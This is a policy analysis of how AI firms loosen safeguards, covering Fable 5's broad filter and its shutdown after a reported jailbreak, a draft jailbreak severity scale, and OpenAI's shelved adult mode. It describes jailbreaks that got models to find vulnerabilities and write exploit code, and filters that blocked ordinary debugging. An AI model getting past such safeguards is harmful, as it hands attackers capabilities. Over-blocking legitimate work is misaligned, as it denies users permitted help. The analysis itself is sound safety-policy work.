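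Commercial pressure is easier to see in September, when Anthropic introduced Fable 5.1 as a response to customer feedback on price, data retention and safeguards. Joseph Perla, founder of a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions, though Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* quotes no customer directly. Axios also noted that observers expected Anthropic to file for a stock market listing that month, and that OpenAI had not yet released its rival model Astra.

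The change may be justified even if the motive was commercial. A filter that drives programmers away by blocking ordinary debugging has a real fault, and the published tests suggest that the new filter still catches the harmful requests that Anthropic knows how to test for. But a company under this much pressure would have had the same reasons to loosen the filter if the results had been slightly worse. If Anthropic had set a pass mark in June, before its customers started to leave, the results could have been judged against it.

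### A broad filter or a later launch

Anthropic argues that launching Fable 5 with strict restrictions was better than holding it back. Its researchers could not yet build a precise biology filter in June, and it estimated that waiting for much better safeguards would have delayed the model by "weeks or months". The broad filter let programmers, lawyers and everyone else use Fable 5 in the meantime.

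The dates support this. The better biology filter arrived 59 days after launch, and export controls made Fable 5 unavailable for 19 of those days. Compared with delaying the launch until the filter was ready, people in other fields gained about 40 days of use. Biologists lost little, since they would have had to use an Opus model either way, though they did have to put up with interruptions and a product that worked for everyone else.

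Anthropic could also have launched in June with the narrower filter it had used on earlier models, which blocked only a small selection of questions related to biological weapons. It decided against this because it worried about well-resourced groups that might want help with risky research, and because newer models could do more real scientific work. If those concerns were justified, starting with a broad filter and loosening it in August was the best of the three options, because a company cannot take back help it has already given to someone building a weapon.

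This argument justifies a strict start, but it does not explain why Anthropic could not publish its conditions for loosening at the same time. The makers of the intensive-care monitor can fix the largest loss of sensitivity they will accept before they know how well their retrained software will perform. Anthropic could have set its conditions in June in the same way, even if it did not know how good its next classifier would be.

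A filter that blocks almost all of biology misses very little, so nearly any useful replacement will miss slightly more. Deciding in advance would have been uncomfortable for Anthropic, because it would have had to write down how many extra misses it would tolerate from Fable 5's filter in a field where a single miss could be catastrophic. It had to make some judgment of this kind anyway before it released the August filter, and in June it could have done so before the complaints began.

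## Claude Fable 5: withdrawal, return and a scale for judging jailbreaks

Three days after Fable 5's general release, the US government restricted it far more tightly than any of Anthropic's filters did. The order followed reports of a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model to get past its safeguards. Neither Anthropic nor the government had published a rule for how serious a jailbreak must be to justify withdrawing a model, or what must happen before the model can return.

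### From a phone call to a worldwide shutdown

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, were testing Fable 5 when they got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Amazon told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned the finding to White House officials on 11 June, during a call about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did so that day. At least five other companies called officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

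The next afternoon, the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a source at the company told Axios. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required the company, "until further notice", to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had shut off both models for everyone.

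Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) cites a person close to Anthropic as saying that the company had worked with the government to test Fable 5 before launch and had received its approval. That approval evidently did not settle what would happen if someone later found a jailbreak.

### The government's reasons

The next day David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave the administration's account, saying that a trusted partner had found a way past the barrier between Fable 5 and the full hacking abilities of Mythos. He said officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Amodei refused. In Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), Sacks argues that a bypass letting people operate a cyberweapon is hard to dismiss as minor,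 and that Anthropic had lobbied for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon. The argument has some force because Anthropic had justified releasing Fable 5 by the strength of its safeguards and could not easily treat a gap in them as unimportant.

Lutnick's letter gave a different reason, that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia might use the models. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026), a senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" and described a loss of trust. Officials had told the company that this launch would be the first test of a new executive order on AI.

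Some of the distrust began before Fable 5. Herrera and Nolan, citing the Washington Post, write that the National Security Agency (NSA) was pushing for emergency controls before the launch. Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to the list of those approved to use Mythos, including a South Korean telecoms firm that officials suspected of having ties to China. A source close to the company said Anthropic quickly cut off a telecoms company when the government asked.

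An official also told Axios that the order left out rival models because none of them surpassed the bar Mythos had set. Any model that did would have to go through the administration, so that the government could strengthen its own defences first.

These concerns would call for different remedies.

| Concern | What might resolve it |
|---|---|
| The reported jailbreak | A filter that blocks it |
| Anthropic's response to the warning | Closer cooperation with officials |
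| Foreign access to Mythos | Stricter vetting of trusted partners |
| Hacking ability at the level of Mythos | Time to strengthen government systems |

The jailbreak probably wasn't the only concern, since the order also covered Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards to bypass. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, later told Congress that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks. S&P Global (2026) reports that he also confirmed that other agencies had not formally reviewed the order and said the law did not require them to review this kind of letter.

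### Anthropic's reply

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objects that the government's letter gave no details and that officials had supplied only "verbal evidence" of a narrow jailbreak. It argues that if every developer had to recall a widely used model over such a finding, all launches of frontier models would halt. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wants a transparent process set out in law.

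The company also denied that it had refused to fix anything. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, cites a Politico report that Amodei had resisted requests to take Fable 5 off the market voluntarily. The two accounts may be partly compatible, because Anthropic could have been willing to repair the filter but not to withdraw the model in the meantime.

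Anthropic then tested other models on the problems in Amazon's report. Many less capable models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the same exploit demonstration. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic.

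These tests are good evidence that Amazon's examples gave attackers little they did not already have, but weaker evidence about what else the jailbreak could do. A problem that every model can solve is too easy to show what the best model would do with a harder one. A more informative test would check whether the jailbreak lets Fable 5 find vulnerabilities that Mythos 5 can find and weaker models cannot. Anthropic maintains that the jailbreak exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but it describes no test of this kind.

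### What brought the model back

Sacks had said that the administration wanted to lift the restriction once Anthropic patched the jailbreak. But according to press accounts cited by Herrera and Nolan, officials also insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass. Anthropic could patch the jailbreak in weeks, but many security experts think no developer can build safeguards like that, so Fable 5 might never have returned if the government had held to this demand.

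On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. Four days later Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, citing an evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by them. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) notes it was not immediately clear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials.

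Fable 5 came back on 1 July with a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic wrote that in the remaining cases, the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. Those cases matter because attackers can retry. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting past the classifier, someone who made 100 attempts would have about a 63% chance of getting past it at least once. The 99% figure also measures the classifier's performance against this technique only.

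The classifier gave better protection but flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, and these requests then went to Opus 4.8. Anthropic did not say how many more were flagged. It promised to reduce false positives but set no date or target, and it did not loosen the cybersecurity filter until September.

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after the change. Anthropic reports that CAISI's testers agreed the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong", apparently even before the change. If that is accurate, the new filter is unlikely to be the whole reason the government changed its mind. Anthropic had also promised the government earlier access to important new models, prompt notice of significant jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. These promises would have helped to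 repair trust, but outsiders cannot tell how much they influenced the decision.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Part of the dispute was about whether this jailbreak was serious, and the AI industry had no agreed way to decide. In early July Anthropic published a draft scale, developed with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale has five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

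An assessor scores a jailbreak on four axes:

- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available. The top score, 4, is for output that matches an expert's work or greatly speeds experts up, with severe consequences if someone misuses it.
- **Breadth** is the number of different targets or kinds of attack for which the same technique works. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores 0.
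- **Ease of weaponization** is how little effort and skill with language models an attacker needs to get from the technique to a working attack.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker can obtain the technique. A public one gets the full score. One that takes months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, gets 0.

The assessor adds the four scores, and the total determines the initial level. But if capability gain is 0, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however broad, easy or well known it is.

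*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes two of Anthropic's examples, one from each end of the scale. The first, rated CJS-4, is a publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks. Because it is public, it gets the full score for discoverability and takes little skill to use. It should also score high on breadth because it works on so many tasks. Its capability gain must be above 0, since scoring stops when the gain is 0. The second example concerns SQL injection, a common attack on the databases behind websites, and uses material from ordinary tutorials. It adds nothing to what an attacker can already look up, so its capability gain is 0 and it rates CJS-0.

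Adding the scores can produce odd rankings. Suppose all four axes ran from 0 to 4, and an assessor scored two invented jailbreaks.

| Jailbreak | Capability gain | Breadth | Ease of weaponization | Discoverability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public prompt that helps slightly with many kinds of attack | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 13 |
| Confidential technique that reveals one disastrous flaw in widely used software | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 6 |

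The public prompt scores more than twice as high as the disastrous flaw, though many security teams would worry more about the flaw. The rating also depends heavily on the lowest step of the first axis. If the assessor gave the public prompt 0 for capability gain instead of 1, its total of 13 would no longer matter and it would fall to CJS-0.

That step is also where Anthropic and the government disagreed in June. If Anthropic's tests were right, the technique in Amazon's report gave no capability gain and would rate CJS-0. If, as officials believed, it gave access to the full abilities of Mythos, it would score near the top of the first axis. With a shared scale, both sides would have known that they needed to check how much capability the technique added, but they would still have had to do the testing.

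### A level that judgment can only raise

Assessors may raise the calculated level if they think the scores understate the danger, but they may not lower it. Anthropic lists possible reasons for raising it, including a jailbreak that developers cannot fix soon, one that becomes worse in combination with other known gaps, and a single output dangerous enough to require a response by itself. The last reason would cover the disastrous flaw in the table.

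This rule suits a scale that a company may apply to its own products. A developer with an important launch next week has many reasons to rate a jailbreak as less serious than it looks, and the floor prevents it from using general arguments to lower an inconvenient rating. Trials are similarly lopsided when they require less evidence to stop for harm than for benefit.

However, the floor protects only the total, so a developer under pressure could still choose lower scores on the axes. Capability gain is the obvious one to lower because a 0 there overrides everything else. The rule would work better if someone other than the developer scored that axis, or if the developer had to publish the comparison behind its score.

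The floor also does not prevent overreaction. If the June order was a mistake, it was because it treated a minor jailbreak as a major one, and the draft would still let an assessor raise a low score to critical. Assessors need that discretion because no rubric will anticipate every danger, but Anthropic could require them to give their reason in writing and to review any increase after a set period.

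### A baseline that moves

Capability gain depends on what other tools can do at the time of the assessment. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. In two hypothetical examples, someone jailbreaks a model at that time and gets it to find the flaw when no other tool can, which would make the jailbreaks serious. In a third, someone gets a present-day model to find the same flaw. Every scanner now detects it, so the capability gain is 0 and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0.

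Anthropic draws the boundary of its filter in a similar way. It aims to block Fable 5 from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models cannot find, and treats those they can find as lower risk, though it still blocks many requests in this lower-risk category as part of the safety margin. This comes close to a condition for loosening, but Anthropic did not state how many other models must catch up, who would test them, or how soon it would then change the filter. It expects to keep blocking requests for the riskiest work that legitimate security professionals do, such as penetration testing, until it has better controls to limit access to "known good actors", but it did not set a test for when those controls would be good enough.

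The case for a moving baseline is that a restriction does little good if an attacker can get the same help elsewhere, but it still hinders defenders, who may want to use the best model to find and fix flaws in their own systems. If the baseline never moved, developers would have to keep treating Log4Shell as a secret years after it became public.

But capability gain can fall to 0 for very different reasons. Log4Shell became less dangerous partly because defenders learned to detect and fix it. If attackers instead had five unrestricted models that could find new flaws of the same kind, jailbreaking a sixth would also have a capability gain of 0, even though the world would be much more dangerous than before. The score measures how much one more jailbreak adds, which helps in deciding how urgently to fix it, but not whether the general level of risk is acceptable.

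A moving baseline can also let the least careful developer set the standard for everyone else, and some companies' safety frameworks let them adjust safeguards in response to rivals. The FDA avoids a similar problem by having device makers compare each update with the original device as well as with the latest version. AI developers could likewise record how their models compare with both the current baseline and a fixed one, such as the tools available in June 2026. The fixed comparison would show how much help attackers had gained in total, even if no single release had added much.

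### Scores and responses

Anthropic ties a specific response only to the most severe class of jailbreak. Once it confirms the severity, it will immediately begin deploying preliminary mitigations. Its example is a jailbreak that someone is already using to devastate power grids or banking systems, so even a quick response would come too late to prevent much of the harm. Anthropic also promised to monitor its main reporting channels around the clock and to notify the government of "significant" jailbreaks, but it did not specify which severity levels count as significant. A researcher who reports a CJS-3 jailbreak would not know whether to expect a new filter within a day or a month, or whether Anthropic would consider withdrawing the model.

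Researchers already complain about this uncertainty. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Gleave draws on experience at FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many developers. Companies listen to its reports, but they dispute how severe the problems are, set their own timetables for fixing them, and do not guarantee that they will act. A common scale might reduce disputes about severity, but unless it came with a deadline for each level, companies would still set their own timetables and give no guarantee of acting.

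Experience in software security suggests that the score alone should not decide how to respond to a jailbreak. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), on which Anthropic modelled its proposal, rates software flaws from 0 to 10, and for years US agencies used those ratings to set repair deadlines. According to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026), the government has since replaced that approach because the basic score ignores whether anyone is exploiting a flaw and whether the affected system is exposed. Likewise, a jailbreak matters less in a customer-service chatbot than in a model that can change a company's production systems. The article also questions whether people will trust a scale maintained by the companies whose models it rates, and suggests that an independent standards group maintain it instead.

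The July draft appears to be the latest published version as of December 2026, and Anthropic still seems to use the draft's vocabulary. In September, Anthropic reported no evidence of a "critical severity jailbreak" for Fable 5.1, which leaves open whether anyone had found one at the level below.

### CNAS's proposal for the government

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, had made its own proposal on 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) recommends that CAISI and the NSA meet AI companies every month to discuss whether attackers or defenders have the advantage. The two agencies would also run a standing process to reproduce each new jailbreak, try it on other companies' models, judge its severity and share the result across the government. The government would then match its response to the severity.

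| Question | Anthropic's draft | CNAS |
|---|---|---|
| How dangerous is what it unlocks? | Capability gain | Unlocks |
| How many tasks does it work on? | Breadth | Universality |
| How many people could use it? | Discoverability and ease of weaponization | Diffusion |
| Does it work in long, independent tasks? | No separate axis | Depth |
| How do the scores combine? | Added, then raised if necessary | No formula |

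Depth is a useful addition because a jailbreak that gets one forbidden answer may be much less dangerous than one that keeps working while the model carries out an attack over several hours. CNAS also asks whether the abilities a jailbreak unlocks are already available elsewhere, so the baseline for its assessment would also change over time.

The larger difference is who does the testing. In June, Anthropic itself compared Fable 5 with other models after the government had acted. Under CNAS's plan, government testers would make that comparison before officials chose a response, and neither side would have to rely on the other's description of the jailbreak. The government would still need a quick temporary measure when waiting for the tests might be dangerous.

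CNAS lists possible responses, from patching the jailbreak to checking users' identities or cutting off public access, but gives no formula or thresholds for choosing among them, so officials would still decide case by case. Neither CNAS nor Anthropic's draft sets a condition for restoring access. The law is not much clearer. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that Lutnick relied partly on a power to impose "interim controls" on emerging technology, and doubts that letting a foreigner use a model counts as an export. Interim controls should be temporary, but "until further notice" doesn't indicate when they will end.

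The government could have specified in the order when the controls would end, even without knowing how the tests would turn out. For example, the controls might have lapsed after 14 days unless CAISI found that the jailbreak gave attackers abilities they could not get from other available models. In case testing ran slowly, officials could have been allowed to extend the deadline once if they published a reason. Anthropic could have set a similar date for reviewing its stricter filter, so that programmers would know when the company would next decide whether to keep blocking their harmless requests.

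## ChatGPT: a promised date for loosening, and what happened to it

Anthropic gave no date for loosening Fable 5's filters. Eight months before Fable 5 launched, OpenAI had announced that adults would be able to use ChatGPT for erotica from December 2025, but it did not specify what conditions had to be met by then.

### Restrictions added over mental health

Since early 2023, OpenAI has trained its models not to give self-harm instructions and to respond with support instead. In August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued the company, alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to his death. That month, OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) described two weaknesses in the safeguards. The training could become less effective in very long conversations, so the model might suggest a helpline at first and give a harmful answer many messages later. The classifiers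 that block harmful answers also sometimes underestimated how serious the content was, and OpenAI was adjusting their thresholds to catch more harmful content.

OpenAI then added more restrictions. In September it began testing a system that switches emotional conversations to a stricter model, according to The Decoder, a news site about AI. On 3 October the company updated ChatGPT's default model to recognise signs of distress more reliably.

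Eleven days later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the company would reverse course. In a post quoted in Axios' *OpenAI says yes to "erotica" for adult users* (2025), he wrote that OpenAI had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of caution, which made it less useful and enjoyable for many people with no mental health problems. He said the company had now mitigated the serious problems and had new tools, so it could "safely relax the restrictions in most cases". Sherwood News quotes him as saying that erotica for "verified adults" would follow in December, "as we roll out age-gating more fully".

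The post implies two conditions, that OpenAI has the mental health problems under control and that it can tell adults from children. Altman declared the first condition met without defining it, and he gave no acceptable error rate for the second.

### What OpenAI published, and when

Altman's post contained no figures. Thirteen days later, OpenAI published some in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The company estimated how many users show signs of distress in a given week, and compared the October model with older ones on deliberately difficult conversations.

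| Area | Weekly users showing signs | Acceptable answers, August model | Acceptable answers, October model | Fall in bad answers compared with GPT-4o, judged by clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 27% | 92% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 0.15% | 77% | 91% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 50% | 97% | 42% |

These percentages are small, but 0.15% of every 100 million users is 150,000 people a week. OpenAI also estimated that answers falling short of its standards had become 65% to 80% less common in real use.

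The model probably improved, since the automated tests, the clinicians and the live traffic all suggest it did. But the automated scores in the middle columns exaggerate the improvement. *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says OpenAI built these tests around cases its existing models handled badly. The August model was therefore bound to score poorly, and almost any different model would have scored better, even one that made just as many mistakes on other cases.

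The clinicians' results suggest a smaller gain. In the automated test on psychosis and mania, bad answers fell from 73% to 8%, a drop of about 89%. Clinicians found a drop of 39%, even though they compared the October model with GPT-4o, which OpenAI had already described as worse than the August model in mental health emergencies. The two tests used different conversations, which may explain some of the gap. Clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time about whether an answer was acceptable.

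A more basic problem is that OpenAI tested the model with the new protections in place, then used the results to support loosening them. The tests could show that a more careful ChatGPT handled distress better, but not what would happen once it acted like a close friend or wrote erotica for someone already too attached to it. To find that out, OpenAI would have had to test the looser version, perhaps with a small group of consenting adults.

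### Adler's objection and Altman's defence

Steven Adler, who used to lead product safety at OpenAI, asked the company to prove its claim. In a New York Times essay, syndicated as DT Next's *Moral hazard*, he describes why OpenAI had banned erotica. In 2021 his team discovered that a customer's role-playing game was using OpenAI's models to write sexual fantasies, some of which involved children or violent abductions. By one analysis, more than 30% of players' conversations were explicitly lewd. After months of debate, OpenAI prohibited erotic uses, mainly because some users became intensely attached to chatbots and the company had no tools to manage this safely.

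The ban therefore began with a condition of sorts, that OpenAI would not allow erotica until better tools existed. When Altman mentioned "new tools", he seemed to be saying that this condition had been met. But OpenAI never published what the tools had to achieve, so nobody could check whether the new ones were good enough.

Adler wanted regular reports on mental health risks, perhaps quarterly, like those that social media companies publish on other harms. Deepfake Watch also quotes him criticising OpenAI for giving the share of users in distress "without comparison to rates from the past few months". This is only partly fair, since OpenAI did compare the behaviour of its old and new models. But without earlier figures for users, the public could not tell whether fewer people were in distress. Even those figures could mislead, because the share can rise when more distressed people sign up,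 without ChatGPT having harmed anyone.

Altman defended the policy by appealing more to freedom than to evidence. He wrote that OpenAI is "not the elected moral police of the world" and compared the policy to R-rated films, which adults may watch and children may not. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*, reports that Altman also promised to keep blocking content that harms others and to treat users in a mental health crisis differently from other users.

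This argument is serious because adults can buy erotic novels without anyone asking about their mental health, and OpenAI's own figures suggest that the restrictions burdened many people to protect a few. A company that applies rules designed for the most vulnerable to every adult is making a large choice for them. But the comparison with films is weaker on Adler's main worry, because a film does not answer the viewer, remember her problems or seem to love her back. The comparison also leaves open how reliable the age check must be, since someone could agree that adults should have erotica and still think that a system that lets in too many children is not ready.

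Commercial motives may also have played a part. Two months earlier, Altman had said he was proud that OpenAI had resisted temptations such as a "sex bot avatar", which could increase growth but conflict with its long-term goals. Rival companies already offered sexualised companions. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, suggested that such a public announcement was partly a signal to users who were demanding the change (Nolan, 2025, *Sam Altman wants to 'treat adults like adults'*).

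### Two delays and a retreat

OpenAI had presented its eight-member Expert Council on Well-Being and AI hours before Altman's post. At a briefing in December, an executive moved the launch of "adult mode" to the first quarter of 2026. In January the company began rolling out age prediction, which estimates whether users are under 18 from signals such as the times of day they are active and the topics they discuss.

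The council discussed adult mode that same month. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which draws on Wall Street Journal reporting, reports that the members unanimously opposed it. They feared that erotica would make some people emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and that minors would gain access. One warned that OpenAI might create a "sexy suicide coach". But the company had already told them that it planned to go ahead. A clinical trial's sponsor can also reject its monitoring committee's advice, but it asks for that advice before deciding.

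In early March OpenAI postponed the launch again, this time without a new date. A spokesperson said the company wanted to work on things that mattered to more users, such as the model's intelligence and personality, according to Engadget's *OpenAI is reportedly pushing back the launch of its 'adult mode'*. Later that month the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shelved the plan indefinitely.

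### What the 12% figure measured

Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* relays the Journal's reporting that OpenAI's system for classifying users by age "at one point" classified minors as adults in about 12% of cases. That rate is a share of minors, so with roughly 100 million under-18s using ChatGPT each week, the system would have treated about 12 million of them as adults.

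The figure appears to come from inside OpenAI, since the Journal reported it but did not run the test. The published reports do not give the date of the measurement, the number of accounts or how the testers knew users' real ages. OpenAI replied that its system performs to industry standards and that no such system will ever be foolproof. That may be true, but an industry standard is useful as a condition for loosening restrictions only if the company states the number it must meet.

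The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) reports an error rate of about 10% in internal testing and describes this as meaning that one in ten users could end up in the wrong group. That is different from the share of teenagers treated as adults. If the system misjudged 10% of all users, most of the mistakes could be adults treated as teenagers, which is annoying but fairly harmless.

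OpenAI had told Fortune that ChatGPT would treat people as under 18 whenever it was unsure, and that adults could then prove their age. As an invented example, suppose ChatGPT has 100 million users who are minors and 800 million who are adults, and OpenAI demands more certainty before it treats anyone as an adult. If the share of minors mistaken for adults fell from 12% to 4%, and the share of adults mistaken for minors rose by 15 percentage points, 8 million fewer minors would be treated as adults and 120 million more adults would have to prove their age. A company has to choose a balance between these two errors, and OpenAI could have published its choice before December.

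The number of exposed minors also depends on what "verified" meant. If every user of adult mode had to show identification, the 12% would matter much less, because a teenager whom the system mistook for an adult would still have to pass the identification check. The Next Web reports that OpenAI's approach relied on prediction rather than firm identity checks. If so, the company weakened one of its two rough conditions between the announcement and the planned launch.

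### What blocked the change

Several obstacles came up between October and March, and OpenAI had named few of them.

| Obstacle | What OpenAI had said about it in October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Minors whom the system treated as adults | It would verify adults, with no maximum error rate |
| Models trained on sexual material also wrote scenes of illegal acts, which were hard to filter out | It would keep blocking content that harms others |
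| Advisers' fear of emotional dependence | It had already mitigated the serious mental health problems |
| Staff doubts about whether erotica served the company's mission | Nothing |
| Investors' doubts about profits and reputation | Nothing |
| More urgent work on other features | Nothing |

The first obstacle comes closest to a stated condition. But OpenAI did not announce that adult mode had failed an age test, and outsiders cannot tell whether a 5% miss rate would have been low enough. The Next Web suggests that the investors may have been decisive. Some asked why the company would risk its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside".

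Defenders of case-by-case judgment can point out that OpenAI reached a reasonable outcome without needing a written rule, since it noticed serious problems and did not release the product. But if the investors did have the deciding influence, the same safety problems might not have stopped a more profitable feature. The promised date did little good either, because it let outsiders see that the plan was late but gave staff and advisers no agreed standard to apply when they thought the product wasn't ready.

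When OpenAI shelved the plan, it told the Financial Times that it would study the long-term effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding on a product. This is a better starting point than a date because the research addresses the question that Adler and the council raised. The research would become a condition for loosening the restriction if OpenAI also said what result would lead it to go ahead.

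### Tighter limits in October 2026

By the autumn of 2026 OpenAI was tightening ChatGPT again. On 30 October it announced that ChatGPT would stop giving teenagers practical information about weapons and security systems, even when the question looks harmless and the user shows no sign of violent intent. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks* that other limits will apply to users of every age. ChatGPT will not reconstruct past mass attacks or compare in detail how much harm they caused. It will also be able to end conversations in which someone seems fixated on violence, and OpenAI may pause an account after several such conversations.

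The limit for teenagers is a deliberate safety margin. A 16-year-old who asks how an alarm system works for a school project will probably get a less useful answer, and OpenAI has accepted that tradeoff. The rule on past attacks applies even to details available elsewhere online. Anthropic's scale for jailbreaks would count such details as no gain in capability. OpenAI therefore seems to be concerned about a different danger, perhaps that a chatbot could worsen a user's obsession by assembling scattered facts on request.

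OpenAI did not publish a condition for removing these limits or a measure of how many harmless questions they will block. It had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter. This indicates that the problem is real, but it doesn't show whether these limits will reduce it. Weaker evidence can justify tightening, as it can justify stopping a trial for harm, but OpenAI still needs a way to find out later whether the limits work. The company has promised a Community Safety Report on violence prevention for early 2027. If it repeats the report with the same measures, readers will be able to make the comparisons over time that Adler wanted, though for violence rather than mental health.

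Unlike the limits that apply to everyone, the limits for teenagers depend on recognising which users are teenagers. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, updated three weeks before the announcement, found that test accounts registered to adults never switched to the teen version over many days, even after testers gave their age as 13. The institute belongs to the advocacy group Common Sense Media and gets some of its funding from AI companies. OpenAI said on 30 October that it had strengthened age prediction and now keeps checking for new signals, but it gave no new miss rate.

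### How a new model can loosen a restriction

A company can also loosen a protection without announcing it, or even deciding to do so. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), the system card for an October update to two models, scores answers to users under 18 separately. One model's under-18 score for sexual content reportedly fell from 0.984 to 0.904.

In OpenAI's earlier system cards, such a score is the share of answers that do not break the company's rules. If it means the same here, the eight-point drop means that unsafe answers rose sixfold, from 1.6% to 9.6% of the test. The test probably consists of difficult cases, like OpenAI's earlier ones, so errors in ordinary conversations may be much rarer and may not have risen sixfold.

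Chance might explain part of the fall. If the test had 125 prompts, the scores would mean 2 unsafe answers before and 12 after. Chance alone would produce a gap that large in about one comparison in a hundred, but a card with 20 comparisons would have almost a one-in-five chance of containing at least one gap that large. OpenAI could find out by running the test again with new prompts.

This can happen without anyone wanting a looser rule. Much of the protection comes from how the company trained the model, not from a separate filter that stays in place when the model changes. When developers train a more capable model, they have to teach it the safety rules again, and it learns some better and others worse. The company then looks at dozens of results and decides whether to release the model as a whole. If the new model is better at most other things, teenagers get weaker protection even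 though the written policy for them has not changed.

An update that improves safety overall can also weaken some protections. The October 2025 model scored higher than the August version in 12 of 13 categories of forbidden content, but its extremism score fell from 0.933 to 0.925, a difference small enough to ignore. More worryingly, the Youth AI Safety Institute ran the same prompts before and after the launch of ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026 and found that some protections had become worse. After the launch, ChatGPT failed to refer users to crisis support in more than a quarter of the cases that called for it. It still refused explicit sexual roleplay, but a result from one model may not hold for its successor.

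Bringing back an old model can loosen protections too. When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, many users protested that they had lost a friend or a partner, and almost 6,000 people signed a petition to keep the older model. OpenAI eventually restored it. By the company's estimate, GPT-5 gave poor answers in mental health emergencies over 25% less often than GPT-4o, so users who switched back were also choosing a less safe model. OpenAI rerouted sensitive conversations to safer models, which would have reduced the difference, though supporters of GPT-4o complained that it did so without telling them.

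Other safeguards may likewise make up for a weaker score in the October 2026 update. ChatGPT for Teens adds its own classifiers, instructions and settings to whichever model it runs on, and these may catch answers the model should have refused to give. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is unlikely to help, because it covers more extreme dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

To prevent this kind of loosening, OpenAI could set a non-inferiority margin, the largest drop in score it would accept, for each protection it considers essential, and test every new model against it before release. With a margin of 0.02, a model whose score fell from 0.984 to 0.904 would fail, however well it did on other tests. OpenAI would not necessarily have to delay the model for everyone, because it could leave teenagers on the older model until the new one passes. In August 2026 it released new versions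 of GPT-5.6 while keeping the July versions in two of its other products, Codex and Work.

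## What company safety frameworks say about lowering safeguards

OpenAI treated its decisions about whether to allow erotica and what to tell teenagers about weapons as ordinary product choices. The largest AI companies have safety frameworks for dangers that could kill thousands of people. These are published policies that link what a model can do to the safeguards the company will apply. For example, a framework might require strong filters once a model can help a novice make a biological weapon.

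A safety framework could set out when the company may loosen its filters. But the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind contain much more about adding safeguards than about removing them. Their few conditions for removing safeguards depend mostly on the company's own judgment or on what its rivals do.

### The conditions in writing

The table compares the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), and the February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, which the company has since revised.

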